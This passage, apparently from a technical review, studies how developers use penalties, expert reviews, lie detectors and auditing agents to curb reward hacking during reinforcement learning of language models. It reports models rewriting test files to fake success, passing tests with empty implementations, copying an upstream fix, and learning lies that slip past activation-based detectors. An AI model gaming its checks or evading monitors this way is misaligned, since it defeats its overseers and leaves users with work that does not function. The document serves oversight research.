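Li and colleagues tested inverse-probability weighting in Countdown-Code with Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model. The model wrote eight answers to each of 32 problems per update, and the runs again started with about a quarter of outputs cheating. As in the example above, a caught false pass scored −5.94 and the review rate was 28%. An automatic arithmetic check stood in for the expert. The comparison run used the smaller reflected penalty of −0.8 and reviewed whole groups of answers, starting with the groups that had the fewest passes.

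These are the results from one run of each kind, again over the last ten updates:

| Correction | False passes | Correct answers | Reviews used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reflected penalty, groups with the fewest passes first | 0.08% | 43.2% | 1,403 |
| Weighted penalty of −5.94, no normalisation | 0.82% | 38.7% | 1,341 |
| Weighted penalty of −5.94, with normalisation | 19.1% | 42.5% | 1,832 |
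| Weighted penalty that only matches a fail on average, no normalisation | 14.7% | 36.6% | 1,660 |
| Reflected penalty, every pass reviewed | 0.12% | 48.1% | 5,089 |

Adding normalisation to the weighted penalty left false passes at 19%, only slightly below their starting rate, which is consistent with an average push close to zero. The fourth row corresponds to the penalty of −49 in the running example, since both aim at the average score of a fail. Aiming for the reflected target at a 2% review rate would require a penalty of −99 and double the standard deviation to 14.

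Without normalisation, the weighted penalty of −5.94 ended almost all the cheating in all three runs, but the models were worse at the game. On 1,000 new problems, their accuracy was 6.1, 11.8 and 7.3 points lower than that of the models trained with the reflected penalty. Between 3.3% and 13.9% of their answers, depending on the run, hit the length limit before they finished. Li and colleagues let the model continue 1,779 of these answers, and only nine turned out to be correct, so the limit doesn't explain the gap.

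Normalisation doesn't explain the difference either. In two runs that used the reflected penalty without normalisation, the share of correct answers at the end of training was 17 and 12 points higher than in the weighted runs.

Li and colleagues also tried a correction proposed by Nazmus Sakib and colleagues, which avoids the floor by scaling the advantages after normalisation. The developer picks whole groups at random and calculates each group's advantages before and after the review, then divides the change by the chance of a review and adds the result to the original advantage. In the group of four false passes and four failures, a review moves each false pass from 0.94 to −0.94, a change of −1.87. Dividing by 0.28 gives −6.68, so a false pass in a reviewed group ends up at −5.75, well below the usual floor of −2.47. It stays at 0.94 in the 72% of cases without a review, so its average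 is −0.94, as in a full review.

This also brought cheating down, to between 0.35% and 2.19%, but the models' accuracy on new problems was 8.0, 11.5 and 10.0 points lower than that of models trained with the reflected penalty. Models trained with a full review came within about two points of the reflected-penalty runs in every case, so the update that the method estimates didn't cause the loss. When Li and colleagues kept the same method but gave groups with fewer passes a higher chance of review, the model recovered 6.8 of the lost points in the one run they tried. They conclude that the randomness of the correction caused the loss, though they haven't identified which part of it was responsible.

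The loss may depend on the task. On the LeetCode puzzles, the group correction matched the reflected penalty in accuracy on new problems. But accuracy barely changed even when cheating was widespread, so a loss probably would not have shown up in that comparison.

### Heavier penalties with fewer reviews

The most direct test of whether penalties can replace reviews is to cut the reviews and raise the penalty. Li and colleagues did this on the LeetCode puzzles, always reviewing the groups with the fewest passes first:

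| Share of passes reviewed | Correction | False passes at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 33% | Penalty of −2.5 | 0.08%, 0%, 0.16% |
| 20% | Penalty of −2.5 | 0.12%, 0.27% |
| 10% | Penalty of −2.5 | 40.2%, 45.0% |
| 10% | Penalty of −11.5 | 7.9%, and rising |
| 10% | Penalty of −2.5, change in advantages multiplied by 3.1 | 0.04% |

With 10% of groups reviewed, there were too few reviews to outweigh the rewards for false passes in the other groups. Raising the penalty to −11.5 reduced false passes only temporarily. They fell to 2.0% of outputs around updates 16 to 20, then rose to 10.2% by updates 36 to 40. When Li and colleagues continued that run with a fresh optimiser, the rate reached 44.9% within ten updates.

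Weighting would set the score at −11.5 for a review rate of 40%, since 3.5 − 6/0.4 = −11.5, and at −56.5 for a rate of 10%. The floor makes it doubtful that −56.5 would have done better than −11.5. In groups where all the passes are false, even −11.5 has almost no more effect than −2.5, and in mixed groups the extra push soon reaches its limit.

In the last row, the developer scales the change in advantages after normalisation, so the floor doesn't apply. This run stopped the cheating as well as the 33% review rate did, with a third of the reviews. It is the best evidence that a larger correction can replace some reviews, but it is a single run in the environment where a loss of accuracy is hard to see. The factor of 3.1 is also modest. At a 2% review rate the developer would need a much larger factor, which would add noise, and none of these runs reviewed less than 10% of passes.

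### Single outputs or whole groups

With the usual penalties, it makes little difference whether a developer spreads random reviews over single outputs or concentrates them on whole groups, but it can matter a great deal with heavy penalties and normalisation. Li and colleagues compared the two at a 40% review rate. With a penalty of 0, reviewing whole groups did slightly better on average, but the difference was within the noise. With a penalty of −11.5, reviewing single outputs led to a final false-pass rate that was 39 points lower in one pair of runs and 32 points lower in another.

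The reason is the same spreading effect that causes problems elsewhere. Consider a group of 16 with eight false passes, two correct answers and six failures. If experts review single outputs 40% of the time, they have a 98% chance of catching at least one of the eight. That one catch lowers the group's average reward and increases the spread, so the advantages of the uncaught false passes shrink too. If experts review whole groups instead, 60% of groups like this one get no review, and all eight false passes in them keep their full reward.

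| Penalty | Push on false passes, whole groups | Push on false passes, single outputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | +0.116 | +0.132 |
| −11.5 | +0.033 | −0.149 |

The advantage depends on frequent reviews. At 2%, single reviews would catch at least one of the eight in only 15% of such groups.

Calculations like these are less reliable for heavy penalties than for light ones. Li and colleagues computed the average push at the start of 39 runs and used its sign to predict whether cheating would end. The prediction was right in 33 runs, but in only one of the four that compared single and group reviews at a penalty of −11.5. Cheating ended in one of the two single-review runs, but came back to 13.7% in the other.

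### When every false pass is caught

Small penalties can work well when detection is certain. Khalifa and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a language model, on about 15,600 worked examples of the Countdown game, 1.2% of which happened to contain cheating. During the reinforcement learning that followed, the model learned to rewrite the test file so that it always reported success. By the end, it did this in more than 96% of its answers.

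They then repeated the training, subtracting a fixed penalty of 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75 from the score of every answer that cheated, where a pass was worth 1. In this game, a wrong answer can pass only if the model edits a file, so a program that compares the files before and after catches every case with very little computation. Cheating fell below 20%, with larger penalties working better, and the model kept improving at the game. Cheating also fell on tasks outside the training. As the penalty rose, the share of passing answers that cheated fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode puzzles.

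Strict instructions did worse. When Khalifa and colleagues firmly warned the model in its prompt not to tamper, it stopped cheating sooner but also stopped solving any problems.

By the break-even formula, even the largest of these penalties is too small, because a caught cheat still scores 0.25 and an honest failure scores 0. The penalties work because GRPO compares each answer with its group. Without normalisation, a penalty of 0.75 puts a caught cheat in a group of four below average if at least one of the other three answers is right. A penalty of 0.50 requires at least two right answers, and a penalty of 0.25 requires all three. As the model improves at the game, more groups contain enough right answers. If no honest attempt solves a problem, the cheat still scores highest and training reinforces it.

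Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, also scored every output, with a less certain detector. They trained a small classifier to read the internal states of Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, as it writes code and estimate whether it is taking a shortcut. Each check adds about 8 milliseconds. With strong penalties based on this estimate, the share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 82–91% to 1–5%, and the model kept its honest, correct solutions. Jiang and colleagues trained the classifier to flag attempted shortcuts even if they failed. This may matter because the habit can survive in outputs that aren't false passes, as it did on the LeetCode puzzles, where correct answers with their own tests sustained the cheating.

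Both experiments check every output, so neither replaces reviews with penalties. They show that moderate penalties are enough when an easy-to-run detector exists, but there usually isn't one for an empty cache that passes its tests.

### When the expert is wrong

Larger penalties also make each expert mistake more harmful. Suppose experts review 2% of passes, give each false pass they find a score of −49, and wrongly reject 5% of the good outputs they see. If 100 of 1,000 passes are false, the experts review 20 passes and, on average, catch two false ones and wrongly reject 0.9 good outputs, so about three in ten penalties fall on good outputs. Once training has cut the false passes to 10 in 1,000, the experts catch only 0.2 false passes on average and wrongly reject 0.99 good outputs, so more than four in five penalties fall on good outputs.

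A good output scores 0.95 on average in both cases, as it would if the same experts reviewed everything. But the whole loss falls on one good output in a thousand. If that output was the only correct answer in its group of four, the penalty changes its normalised advantage from 1.5 to −1.5 and gives each of the three failures 0.5. Without normalisation, its advantage is −36.75 and each failure gets 12.25.

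If experts also miss one in ten false passes, a false pass scores 0.1 on average, which is better than a fail. The developer can fix this by increasing the penalty to about −54.6, but every good output that experts wrongly reject then loses more too.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, studied similar corrections for a cheap evaluator with known error rates. If it accepts a share $\rho_0$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $\rho_1$ of right ones, replacing each score $r$ with

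$$\frac{r - \rho_0}{1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1}$$

gives the true score on average. With error rates of 10% and 20%, a pass becomes 1.29 and a fail becomes −0.14. With rates of 45% each, they become 5.5 and −4.5, and the noise grows with them. Normalisation would cancel this correction completely if a developer applied it to the scores first, since it stretches and shifts every score in the same way.

Their alternative aims to match only the direction of the true update, not its full size. It multiplies each passing output's contribution to the update by $\rho_1$ and each failing one's by $\rho_1 - 1$, so with a 20% rejection rate the weights are 0.2 and −0.8. In their experiments on maths problems, both corrections came close to training with true scores, and the alternative was steadier when errors were frequent. Like the comparison in Countdown-Code, this result favours an update with a known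 bias over a noisier one that is right on average.

The method assumes that experts' errors are random and don't depend on what the output contains. If experts consistently overlook one kind of flaw, outputs with that flaw keep their full reward however large the penalty, and training will tend to produce more of them.

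## Which outputs should the experts review?

A developer who can't make up for missing reviews with a heavier penalty can still choose which outputs to review. The running example picks them at random from those that pass the tests. When Li and colleagues reviewed a random third of the passing outputs on the LeetCode puzzles, the model kept cheating. When they reviewed the same share in an order based only on the test scores, the cheating stopped, even though those scores can't be used to tell which passes are false.

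### Why the scores can't identify a false pass

Suppose a model gives four answers to a prompt and all four pass the tests. Answers 1 and 2 are correct, and answers 3 and 4 are false passes. In a second world, answers 3 and 4 are correct, and answers 1 and 2 are false passes. The tests accept all four answers in both worlds, so training that starts from the same parameters and uses the same random numbers leaves identical records.

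Moya and colleagues use this comparison to prove that the record can't reveal false passes. A program that reads only the record reaches the same verdict in both worlds, so it is wrong in one of them. An alarm for false passes goes off just as often when there are none as when there are many. Even if the developer knows that some passes are false, a program that labels a given pass will be wrong at least half of the time in one of the worlds. An automatic safeguard fails too, because any update that makes false passes rarer and spares correct answers in one world makes correct answers rarer and spares false passes in the other.

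Their simulation of this started with two equally common groups of accepted answers, and ordinary training steadily increased the share of one. The same result would be ideal training if the growing group were the correct answers and reward hacking if it were the false passes. A safeguard that penalises steep updates changed which group gained, but it never helped under both readings.

An expert review distinguishes between possible worlds by ruling out those that disagree with its verdict. The developer then has to use a few verdicts to make an update that also affects the outputs nobody reviewed.

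### Pushing against false passes

Let *P* be the share of outputs that pass, *C* the share that are correct and *H* the share that are false passes. If the tests never reject a correct answer, *P* = *C* + *H*. Ordinary training moves the parameters in the direction that raises *P* fastest, the gradient ∇*P*. Training could also push against ∇*H* with some strength λ, but this may reduce correct answers along with false passes, because both depend on the same parameters.

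Moya and colleagues propose a projected audit correction, which removes the component of ∇*H* along ∇*P* and pushes only against the remainder. The remainder is orthogonal to ∇*P*, so to first order the correction does not change the growth of the pass rate *P*. Since *P* = *C* + *H*, any reduction it makes in false passes (*H*) is matched by an equal increase in correct answers (*C*).

For example, suppose a model has two parameters, with ∇*C* = (2, −1) and ∇*H* = (2, 1), so that ∇*P* = (4, 0). The plain correction pushes against (2, 1) and the projected one against (0, 1). The next table gives the rates at which the two shares change:

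| Strength λ | Plain: correct | Plain: false passes | Projected: correct | Projected: false passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | +8 | +8 | +8 | +8 |
| 2 | +2 | −2 | +10 | +6 |
| 10 | −22 | −42 | +18 | −2 |

The plain correction does well at a strength of 2, but at 10 it destroys correct answers along with false ones. The projected correction never costs correct answers here, but it is weaker, and false passes start to fall only when λ is above 8. In general, if ∇*H*<sub>⊥</sub> is the part of ∇*H* that remains after the projection, they fall when

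$$\lambda\,\lVert \nabla H_\perp \rVert^2 > \nabla H \cdot \nabla P$$

The left side is the strength of the correction and the right side is the pull of ordinary training towards false passes.

The theorem behind this assumes that the reviews cover every false pass the model produces. Fewer reviews can be enough if they give a correction in roughly the same direction as reviewing every false pass would. Random reviews, weighted by one over the audit probability, do this on average, but a single estimate from a few reviews can point the wrong way. The theorem also assumes that the tests accept every correct answer. If they reject some, the number of correct answers can fall even as the number of false passes falls.

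### What the projected correction achieved

Moya and colleagues first tried the method on contextual bandits, simplified models that choose among a fixed set of answers to each prompt. Two-thirds of the answers passed at the start, and ordinary training then raised the pass rate every time. When false passes made up 10% of the initial passes, correct answers became more common throughout. At 30%, correct answers became more common and then rarer, and at 50% they became rarer from the start. In the simplest case, with one correct, one false and one failing answer, the false answer becomes more common relative to the correct one whenever it is already more common.

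With full review, the projected correction made false passes rarer and correct answers more common throughout. The plain correction at the same strength at first made both rarer, as in the last row of the table.

They then trained Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters. It had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a table of rules, which gives a 12-digit answer. The tests checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint with the right last two digits and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint produced a false pass. Training ran for 20 updates of 16 outputs each. These are the averages of five runs on new prompts:

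| Training | Share of passes reviewed | Correct | False passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO alone | 0% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| GRPO with projected correction | 25% | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| GRPO with projected correction | 100% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| GRPO with plain correction | 25% | 96.1% | 3.4% |
| GRPO with plain correction | 100% | 98.4% | 1.2% |

With a quarter of the passes reviewed, the projected correction used 72 reviews per run instead of 293. The projection did not change the final result, but runs reached it sooner with the projection. After five updates, 85% of answers were correct with it and 66% without it.

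So few reviews may have been enough because Moya and colleagues rescale every correction to the length of the ordinary training step, or to a fixed minimum if that is longer. The weighting by one over the audit probability therefore cancels out, and one caught false pass triggers a correction as large as ten would. The rescaling avoids both the floor that group normalisation puts under a penalty and the huge steps that a score of −49 can cause. But the method still needs to catch a false pass in most updates, and a 2% review rate would have meant about six reviews in the whole run.

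The task was also easy, because the model had already practised the correct method on worked examples and used it in almost a third of its answers. On the harder Countdown-Code game, Li and colleagues found that the original projection broke the model within one step, so they adapted it to their optimiser. With 28% of passes reviewed, the adapted version ended with 65% false passes, up from about a quarter, while the plain correction ended with 15%. The adaptation loses the original guarantee, so this isn't a clean test of the method. But the result suggests that a correction may fail in a larger training run if it leaves the reward for false passes in place and relies on outweighing it.

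### Why a lone pass matters most

Li and colleagues change the scores of caught false passes instead, and choose which outputs to review by counting the passes in each group. The count can't tell a developer whether a pass is false, but it does give the size of the reward that a false pass would receive. In a group of *K* outputs with *k* passes, each pass is (*K* − *k*)/*K* above the average score. Dividing by the standard deviation gives every pass an advantage of

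$$\sqrt{\frac{(K-1)(K-k)}{K\,k}}$$

For groups of 16, as in the LeetCode runs, this works out as follows:

| Passes in the group | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 15 | 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advantage of each pass | 3.75 | 2.56 | 1.68 | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0 |

A false pass gets almost seven times as much push when it is the only pass in its group as when it is one of twelve. If every pass in a group is false and the experts review them all, the reflected penalty, which is as far below a fail as a pass is above it, exactly reverses these advantages. Each review then changes the push on a false pass by twice the number in the table. On average, a review is worth that amount multiplied by the chance that the pass is false.

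The resulting rule is to review every pass in the group with the fewest passes, then every pass in the group with the next fewest, and so on until the budget runs out. If the next group is too large for the remaining budget, the developer reviews it with a probability that makes the average cost equal the budget.

Li and colleagues prove that this order leaves the smallest total advantage on false passes among rules that review whole groups, use only the number of passes and give every caught false pass the same score. The proof assumes that the mix of correct and false passes in a group can depend only on the number of passes. Most importantly, it assumes that the value of a review is never negative and never rises with the number of passes. A fixed number of reviews then achieves the most when the groups with the highest value per review are reviewed first. If the values only roughly follow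 this pattern, the rule loses at most a small, known amount per review.

The last condition can fail. Suppose that in groups of four, only 10% of lone passes are false, but 90% of passes are false when three outputs pass. This could happen because a rare success on a hard problem is usually genuine. A review is then worth 0.1 × 2 × 1.5 = 0.3 in the first group and 0.9 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.9 in the second, so the developer should start with the second. Li and colleagues checked the rule on samples of outputs from both of their training environments, using two measures of success. It was the best rule of its kind in 123 of 144 cases and very close to the best in the others.

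### A small batch by hand

Suppose a batch has six groups of four outputs. An output scores 1 if it passes the tests, 0 if it fails, and −1 if it passes but an expert finds that it is wrong.

| Group | Passes | What they are | Advantage of each pass | Total push on false passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | False | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| B | 1 | False | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| C | 2 | Both false | 0.87 | 1.73 |
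| D | 2 | Both correct | 0.87 | – |
| E | 3 | All false | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| F | 3 | All correct | 0.50 | – |

Without reviews, the total push towards false passes is 6.23. A review is worth 3 in groups with one pass, where every pass is false. It is worth 0.87 in groups with two passes and 0.5 in groups with three, because half of those passes are correct. The developer can have experts review up to four of the 12 passes.

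| Rule | Average push on false passes |
| --- | --- |
| No reviews | +6.23 |
| Groups with the most passes first | +4.23 |
| Each group with a probability of one third | +2.08 |
| Groups with the fewest passes first | −1.50 |
| Review everything | −6.23 |

Starting with the fewest passes, the developer reviews A and B, then tosses a coin to choose between C and D. The push is −3.23 if the coin picks C and +0.23 if it picks D, an average of −1.50. Of the three rules with four reviews, only this one discourages false passes.

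The push reaches zero after about 2.3 reviews in this order, or 19% of the passes. With random groups it takes six reviews, or 50%. A 10% budget is too small even in the better order, because it covers 1.2 reviews and leaves the push at +2.63.

### Fewest passes first in training

The break-even formula gave the same 50% for the LeetCode scores. If the developer picks whole groups at random and reviews a third of them, a false pass in a group without correct answers keeps, on average, one third of its original advantage, so training continues to reinforce it. If the developer instead reviews the groups with the fewest passes first, the review rate is 100% where the reward for cheating is largest and zero where a false pass gains little.

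Li and colleagues ran each rule three times, from the same starting model as in their tests of penalties:

| Rule, with a third of passes reviewed | False passes at the end | Reviews used |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Groups with the fewest passes first | 0.08%, 0%, 0.16% | 1,385, 1,314, 1,359 |
| Groups in random order | 36.3%, 51.7%, 45.0% | 2,451, 2,714, 2,561 |
| Single passes at random | 45.6%, 49.9%, 55.8% | About 2,650 on average |

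A run without any reviews ended at 53.4%, so random reviews did little or nothing to stop the cheating. The successful rule used about half as many reviews because the budget was a share of the passes, and there were fewer passes once the cheating had stopped. It also caught false passes more often from the start, in 55% to 63% of its reviews during the first five updates, compared with 44% to 46% for groups in random order.

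The difference held on new problems, where the models trained with random groups cheated in 49% to 62% of their answers and the others in 0.3% or less. Both kinds of model solved the puzzles honestly about equally often. In Countdown-Code, a single run with random groups also failed, ending with 50% false passes compared with 0.08%.

The small batch also matches the runs with smaller budgets, where this rule worked at 20% of passes and failed at 10%. The match is partly luck, because the batch is invented.

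In Countdown-Code, the rule came close to the accuracy of a full review with just over a quarter of the reviews. A rule that used advance knowledge of which passes were false did equally well with 648 reviews instead of 1,403. No developer could use that second rule, but it shows that a better order exists and that more than half of the first rule's reviews were unnecessary.

### When counting passes stops working

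The benefit of reviewing the groups with the fewest passes first depends on catching the cheating early. In LeetCode runs where a caught false pass scored the same as a fail, cheating spread to problems on which most attempts passed. The share of false passes that were in groups with at least 12 passes out of 16 rose from about half to over 80%. By then, reviewing the eight groups with the fewest passes found no more false passes than reviewing eight groups at random. With the reflected penalty, cheating collapsed within ten updates, before it could spread.

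The results also depend on the starting point. In a test that began from a later checkpoint of the unaudited model, a 20% budget no longer stopped the cheating, and 31% of the final outputs were false passes. In the same test, Li and colleagues tried a more refined rule that reviewed only part of some groups. In theory, it should have pushed harder against false passes, but they made up 48% of the final outputs. Li and colleagues didn't find the cause, but they showed that when experts review only part of a group, chance decides which of several similar false passes is penalized, which adds a lot of noise to each update.

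Their evidence comes from two environments, models with 3 and 4 billion parameters, and runs of 40 updates that began after cheating had emerged. The stronger check was also automatic and reliable, which a human expert may not be.

Nazmus Sakib and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite order, with more reviews for groups that have many passes. They want to estimate the full-review update as precisely as possible, and groups with many passes contribute most of the uncertainty when the tests are often wrong. Li and colleagues accept a biased update if it pushes hard against false passes where those passes gain the most. They ran Sakib's correction once with more reviews for groups with few passes, and it recovered most of the lost accuracy, which favours Li's order.

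### Reviews triggered by a lie detector

A pass count is available only when a model makes several attempts at each prompt and a cheap evaluator scores them. The model's internal states could also help decide which outputs the experts review. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) studied SOLiD (Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors), a method Chris Cundy and colleagues introduced in 2025. It applies to training on preferences, where a labeller picks the better of two responses.

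The detector is a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a response, and estimates how likely the response is to be deceptive. Responses that score above a threshold go to an expensive, trusted labeller. The rest go to a cheap labeller, who may be fooled by a confident lie. The labels then train a reward model, which scores every output during reinforcement learning. An expert's verdict can therefore affect many outputs that no expert saw, whereas in the running example it changes one score.

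Training with a detector can teach a model to be honest, or to lie in ways that the detector misses. The outcome depends heavily on the share of lies the detector catches, so Hollinsworth and colleagues recommend a threshold that catches nearly all of them. In SOLiD, the detector affects only the labels and never scores the model directly during reinforcement learning, so the model is under less pressure to disguise its internal states. As a further safeguard, SOLiD penalises the model for drifting far from its original behaviour.

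With a detector that caught 99% of lies in the training data, the rate of undetected deception fell from 34% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 14% for one with 405 billion. Qwen models showed a similar trend. Larger models seem to represent honest and deceptive responses more distinctly, which makes lies easier to detect. Even 14% is far more than the 1% of lies that the detector missed in the training data. Training may have favoured lies that the detector misses, or the detector may work less well on text that the model writes itself.

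The cost of the method depends on how many honest responses the detector flags. Suppose 100 of 1,000 responses are lies and the detector catches 90 of them. The false alarm rates in this table are the ones that Hollinsworth and colleagues measured at that detection rate, for detectors trained on the same kind of data as the model or on another dataset:

| Model and detector | Honest responses flagged | Responses to review | Reviews that find a lie |
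| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, same kind of data | 0.3% | 93 | 97% |
| Llama, other data (MASK) | 3.7% | 123 | 73% |
| Llama, other data (TrueFalseFacts) | 14% | 216 | 42% |
| Qwen, other data (MASK) | 67% | 693 | 13% |

In the last row, the experts would do barely better than by picking responses at random, since 10% of all responses are lies. A detector trained on other models' text had the same problem when an 8-billion-parameter model was learning from its own responses. At high detection rates, it flagged more than half of the honest responses.

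SOLiD-Defer, a variant of the method, rejects every flagged response without asking an expert. It did about as well as the full method when false alarms were rare, but under the conditions in the last row of the table, it would reject two-thirds of the honest responses.

All of these tests used one dataset, in which every lie contradicts something in the conversation. Hollinsworth and colleagues point out that a program that reads only the text would spot such lies more easily than the detector does. An empty cache that passes its tests is a harder case, because the model may not represent it internally as deceptive.

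### Reviewing the tests instead of the outputs

At industrial scale, even a small share of outputs is too many for people to read. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes training in which the model makes 16 attempts at each of 1,568 tasks for every update, or about 25,000 attempts. Reading them all at ten minutes each would take about 4,200 hours. Xiaomi uses AI agents as auditors and puts much of the effort into the tests before training starts.

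A model makes four attempts at each coding task. An auditing agent gets all four, along with the problem statement, the tests, a reference solution and a full log of each attempt. It first works out what a correct solution needs to do and whether the tests check for it. Then it judges each attempt and compares its verdict with the test result. If an attempt passes the tests but the agent judges it incorrect, that suggests the tests are incomplete, and if an attempt fails but the agent judges it correct, that suggests they are too strict. In both cases, the task goes back for review.

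Using an audit to fix a test can affect many more outputs than using it to change one score. If the auditor finds that an empty cache passes, the developer can add a test that stores a value and looks it up again, after which every empty cache fails. A single review of a bad test can therefore replace thousands of reviews of outputs.

A second agent then tries to cheat in each environment, for example by looking for a leftover copy of the solution. Xiaomi closed the gaps the agent found and ran it again until it could find no more. The agent uncovered many ways to cheat that the company hadn't seen in earlier training.

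The model may still find new ways to cheat, so Xiaomi keeps auditing logs during training and sets the reward for confirmed cheating to zero before calculating the advantages. If a failed attempt also scores zero, this is the milder of the two penalties that Li and colleagues compared, and it didn't reliably stop cheating in their runs. But Xiaomi also repairs the environments so that the same trick stops working.

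Xiaomi's examples also show that a reviewer needs to see the model's log, not only the final program. When asked to repair a bug in pytest, a testing tool, the model installed a newer release that already contained the developers' fix and read the code there. The resulting repair may be good code, so an expert who saw only the final program would approve it without knowing that the model had copied the answer.

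The weak point is the auditor, which is itself a language model. If it shares a blind spot with the model in training, the repaired tests and the confirmed cases will miss the same flaws, as Catalini and colleagues warned about using AI to verify AI.

### Choosing between cheap checkers

A developer may also have several cheap evaluators that differ in quality and cost. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) studies how to choose among them when answers arrive one at a time and an expensive check, called an oracle, can settle any case. The method judges answers but doesn't train the model that wrote them.

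For each answer, the method picks one cheap checker at random, with better odds for those that have done well so far. It combines the checker's score with the share of the model's other attempts that gave the same answer. It accepts the answer if the result is high, rejects it if the result is low, and sends anything in between to the oracle. After each oracle verdict, it adjusts that checker's two thresholds and the odds of choosing it again.

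The experiments used two small Qwen models as checkers, costing 10% and 20% as much as the oracle. On 400 maths problems, these were the results:

| Method | Wrong answers accepted | Problems solved | Answers sent to the oracle | Average cost per answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheaper checker only | 77% | 67.8% | 27% | 0.37 |
| Dearer checker only | 58% | 69.8% | 14% | 0.34 |
| Choosing between them | 16% | 73.3% | 20% | 0.31 |

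The cheap checkers were unreliable by themselves, giving wrong answers an average score of about 0.83 out of 1. The combined method still kept its error rates below the 20% target on this dataset and the three others.

It is less clear that choosing between checkers produced the gain. Hajihashemi and Shen report that the method used the cheaper checker for 55% of easy problems and 19% of hard ones. But the reported cost, after subtracting the oracle's share, implies that it used the cheaper one about 87% of the time, which is inconsistent with those rates. Agreement between attempts may have contributed much of the improvement, since the checkers' average scores alone provide so little information.

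### Why some reviews should stay random

Even when a score is clearly in the range for accepting or rejecting, Hajihashemi and Shen send a small random share of answers to the oracle. Without these checks, a threshold that had become too loose would go on accepting wrong answers undetected. Each check uses an oracle query, but in their worst-case bound, cutting the smallest checking probability to a quarter of its value can double the extra loss relative to the best single checker.

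The same problem arises in training, where the mistake also spreads. A rule that reviews only the groups with the fewest passes never checks a group in which nearly every attempt passes. If false passes appear there, they keep their reward and become more common. This happens even if the model doesn't know the rule, because training reinforces whatever the reviews miss. Moya and colleagues point out that, in their correction, a direction that opposes false passes at one stage of training may weaken or even reverse later, and that their guarantee doesn't cover outputs with no chance of review.

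Developers have another reason to choose some outputs at random if the model can read about the rule for choosing them. Zhang and colleagues found that models shown the payoffs rated every factor as unimportant when this let them avoid verification, and that checks that ignore the ratings remove this incentive. For the same reason, Agarwal and colleagues proposed judging a random 5% of the answers that their auditor model doesn't flag.

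Random checks can take up only a small share of the reviews. Suppose 165 of the 256 outputs in a LeetCode update pass, and the developer can review 55. Using 50 reviews on the groups with the fewest passes still covers 30% of all passes, above the 20% that was enough in two runs. The other five can go to random passes in the groups that the rule skips. If 30% of the passes there became false, five reviews would miss all of them 17% of the time, and the 15 reviews from three updates would miss all of them less than 1% of the time. Once a review finds a false pass, the developer can move the remaining reviews to where the false passes are.

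## How many expert reviews show how often the cheap evaluator is wrong?

A developer can also use expert reviews only to measure how many outputs really work. The verdicts then never reach the model, so nobody has to choose a penalty. Two hundred reviews are often enough for a rough estimate, but measuring rare failures takes far more.

### Correcting the pass rate

Suppose a model writes 10,000 outputs and the tests accept 90% of them. Experts review 200 outputs, which the developer picks at random from all 10,000, including the ones that failed. They find 14 false passes and 2 false fails (good outputs that the tests rejected). The tests therefore accepted a net 12 too many outputs in 200, or 6 percentage points, so the developer estimates that 84% of the outputs work.

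Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed the general form of this estimate. If *f* is the cheap score and *Y* the expert's verdict, it is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(Y_i - f(X_i)\big)$$

where the first average covers all *N* outputs and the second covers the *n* that experts reviewed. The standard error, which measures how far the estimate typically is from the truth, is

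$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{Y-f}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

In the example, the verdict minus the score is −1 for 14 outputs, +1 for two and 0 for the other 184. The variance of this difference is 16/200 − 0.06² = 0.0764, and the variance of the test scores is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The standard error is √(0.0764/200 + 0.09/10,000), or about 2.0 points. With the expert verdicts alone, the variance would be 0.84 × 0.16 = 0.1344 and the standard error 2.6 points. The developer would need 344 reviews instead of 200 to match the combined estimate's standard error.

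The same reviews show that the tests are wrong 8% of the time, give or take 1.9 points. They give much less information about each kind of error. About 180 of the 200 reviewed outputs passed, and roughly 8% of those passes are false. Only about 20 failed, and two false fails among 20 are compatible with a true rate from 1% to 32%. A developer who reviews only passes, as in the running example, learns nothing about false fails and can't estimate the share of outputs that work.

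The formula assumes that the reviewed outputs come from the same distribution as the rest, which a random draw guarantees. It also assumes that the outputs are independent of each other, and sixteen answers to one prompt are not. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared training on an ordinary test suite with training on a stricter one, and audited 2,821 rewarded programs that the stricter tests rejected. It confirmed 48% of them as wrong, with a 95% interval from 36% to 61%. Because the false passes were concentrated in certain tasks, that interval is about as wide as 66 independent programs would give. A developer with 200 reviews therefore gets a more precise estimate by spreading them over 200 prompts than over 13.

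The 48% figure is also a reason to be cautious about the stronger check. Stricter tests can reject good code because of a faulty test or a timeout, but the prediction-powered estimate treats every verdict from that check as correct.

### How much cheap scores can save

Cheap scores can also make the estimate worse. If the tests passed a random 90% of outputs whatever their quality, the standard error in the example would rise to 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 from the experts alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes the usual remedy of multiplying every cheap score by a weight λ. The estimate stays right on average for any fixed λ, and with a suitable λ its variance is never higher than that of the expert verdicts alone. The suitable λ is 0 for the random tests and about 0.8 in the original example, where it lowers the standard error only from 1.98 points to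 1.93.

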